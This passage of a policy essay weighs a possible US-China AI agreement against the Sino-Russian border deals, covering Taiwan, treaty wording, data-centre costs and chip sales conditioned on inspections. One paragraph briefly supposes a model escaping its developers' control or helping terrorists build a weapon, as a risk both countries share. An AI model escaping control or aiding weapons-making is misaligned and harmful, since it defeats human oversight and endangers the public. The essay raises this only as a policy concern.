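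Taiwan is a territorial dispute, and a much more dangerous one than the islands in the Amur. Xi raised it again in Shenzhen. A war over Taiwan would end any AI agreement and could destroy the chip factories on which both countries' plans partly depend. The two governments cannot settle the dispute first, so an AI agreement would have to work around it, as the border agreements worked around the Pamirs, although Taiwan is far more central to AI than the Pamirs were to the balance of tanks.

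The governments also lack an agreed vocabulary. The American text of the September agreement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference hardly matters in a statement about a dialogue, because the White House uses its term for all AI. It could matter much more in a treaty, because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the system involved was not capable enough to be covered by the treaty.

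### What could replace the savings

Smaller garrisons saved money that both Russia and China wanted to spend elsewhere. AI offers no obvious equivalent. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, but data centres, unlike garrisons, are supposed to pay for themselves. Most of the money also belongs to companies, so a government that stopped a private data centre would lose tax revenue rather than free up money for other uses.

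Epoch AI expects the total cost of the Horinger site, for example, to rise from $6.4 billion to $13.3 billion by early 2028. Freezing the site at its present size would save Huawei about $7 billion but deprive it of 60,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would probably regard the freeze as a loss, since Chinese companies are short of computing capacity.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that some of the spending is defensive. If American and Chinese companies build quickly mainly because they fear each other, both could slow down without either falling behind. The argument is plausible for the riskiest training, where a company might skip safety tests to avoid being second. It is less convincing for data centres that serve paying customers, which companies would want even without a foreign rival.

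Avoiding a disaster is a better incentive. If a model escaped its developers' control or helped terrorists make a weapon, both countries could suffer, whichever of them had built it. Neither could protect itself fully by regulating only its own companies. But the benefit of preventing a disaster is uncertain and invisible, while the cost of slowing down appears in the next quarter's accounts. Leaders who believe that the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage may decide to take the risk, whereas in the 1990s neither Russia nor China expected to gain anything from a war on the Amur.

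The United States could offer China something it wants in exchange for inspection by selling advanced chips only to declared Chinese sites that admit inspectors. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published the case against large-scale sales. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help its companies close the gap with American ones. China would also keep the chips if the inspectors had to leave.

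Smaller deliveries would reduce that risk. Suppose the United States released 100,000 chips every three months, each time only after inspectors had confirmed that the previous batch was where it should be. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so a year's deliveries would add computing power equal to a little under half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. If China expelled the inspectors, it would keep the chips it had but receive no more. Inspections would have to go both ways, though. If Americans inspected Chinese data centres as a condition of sale but Chinese inspectors never visited American ones, Beijing would have good reason to call the agreement another unequal treaty.
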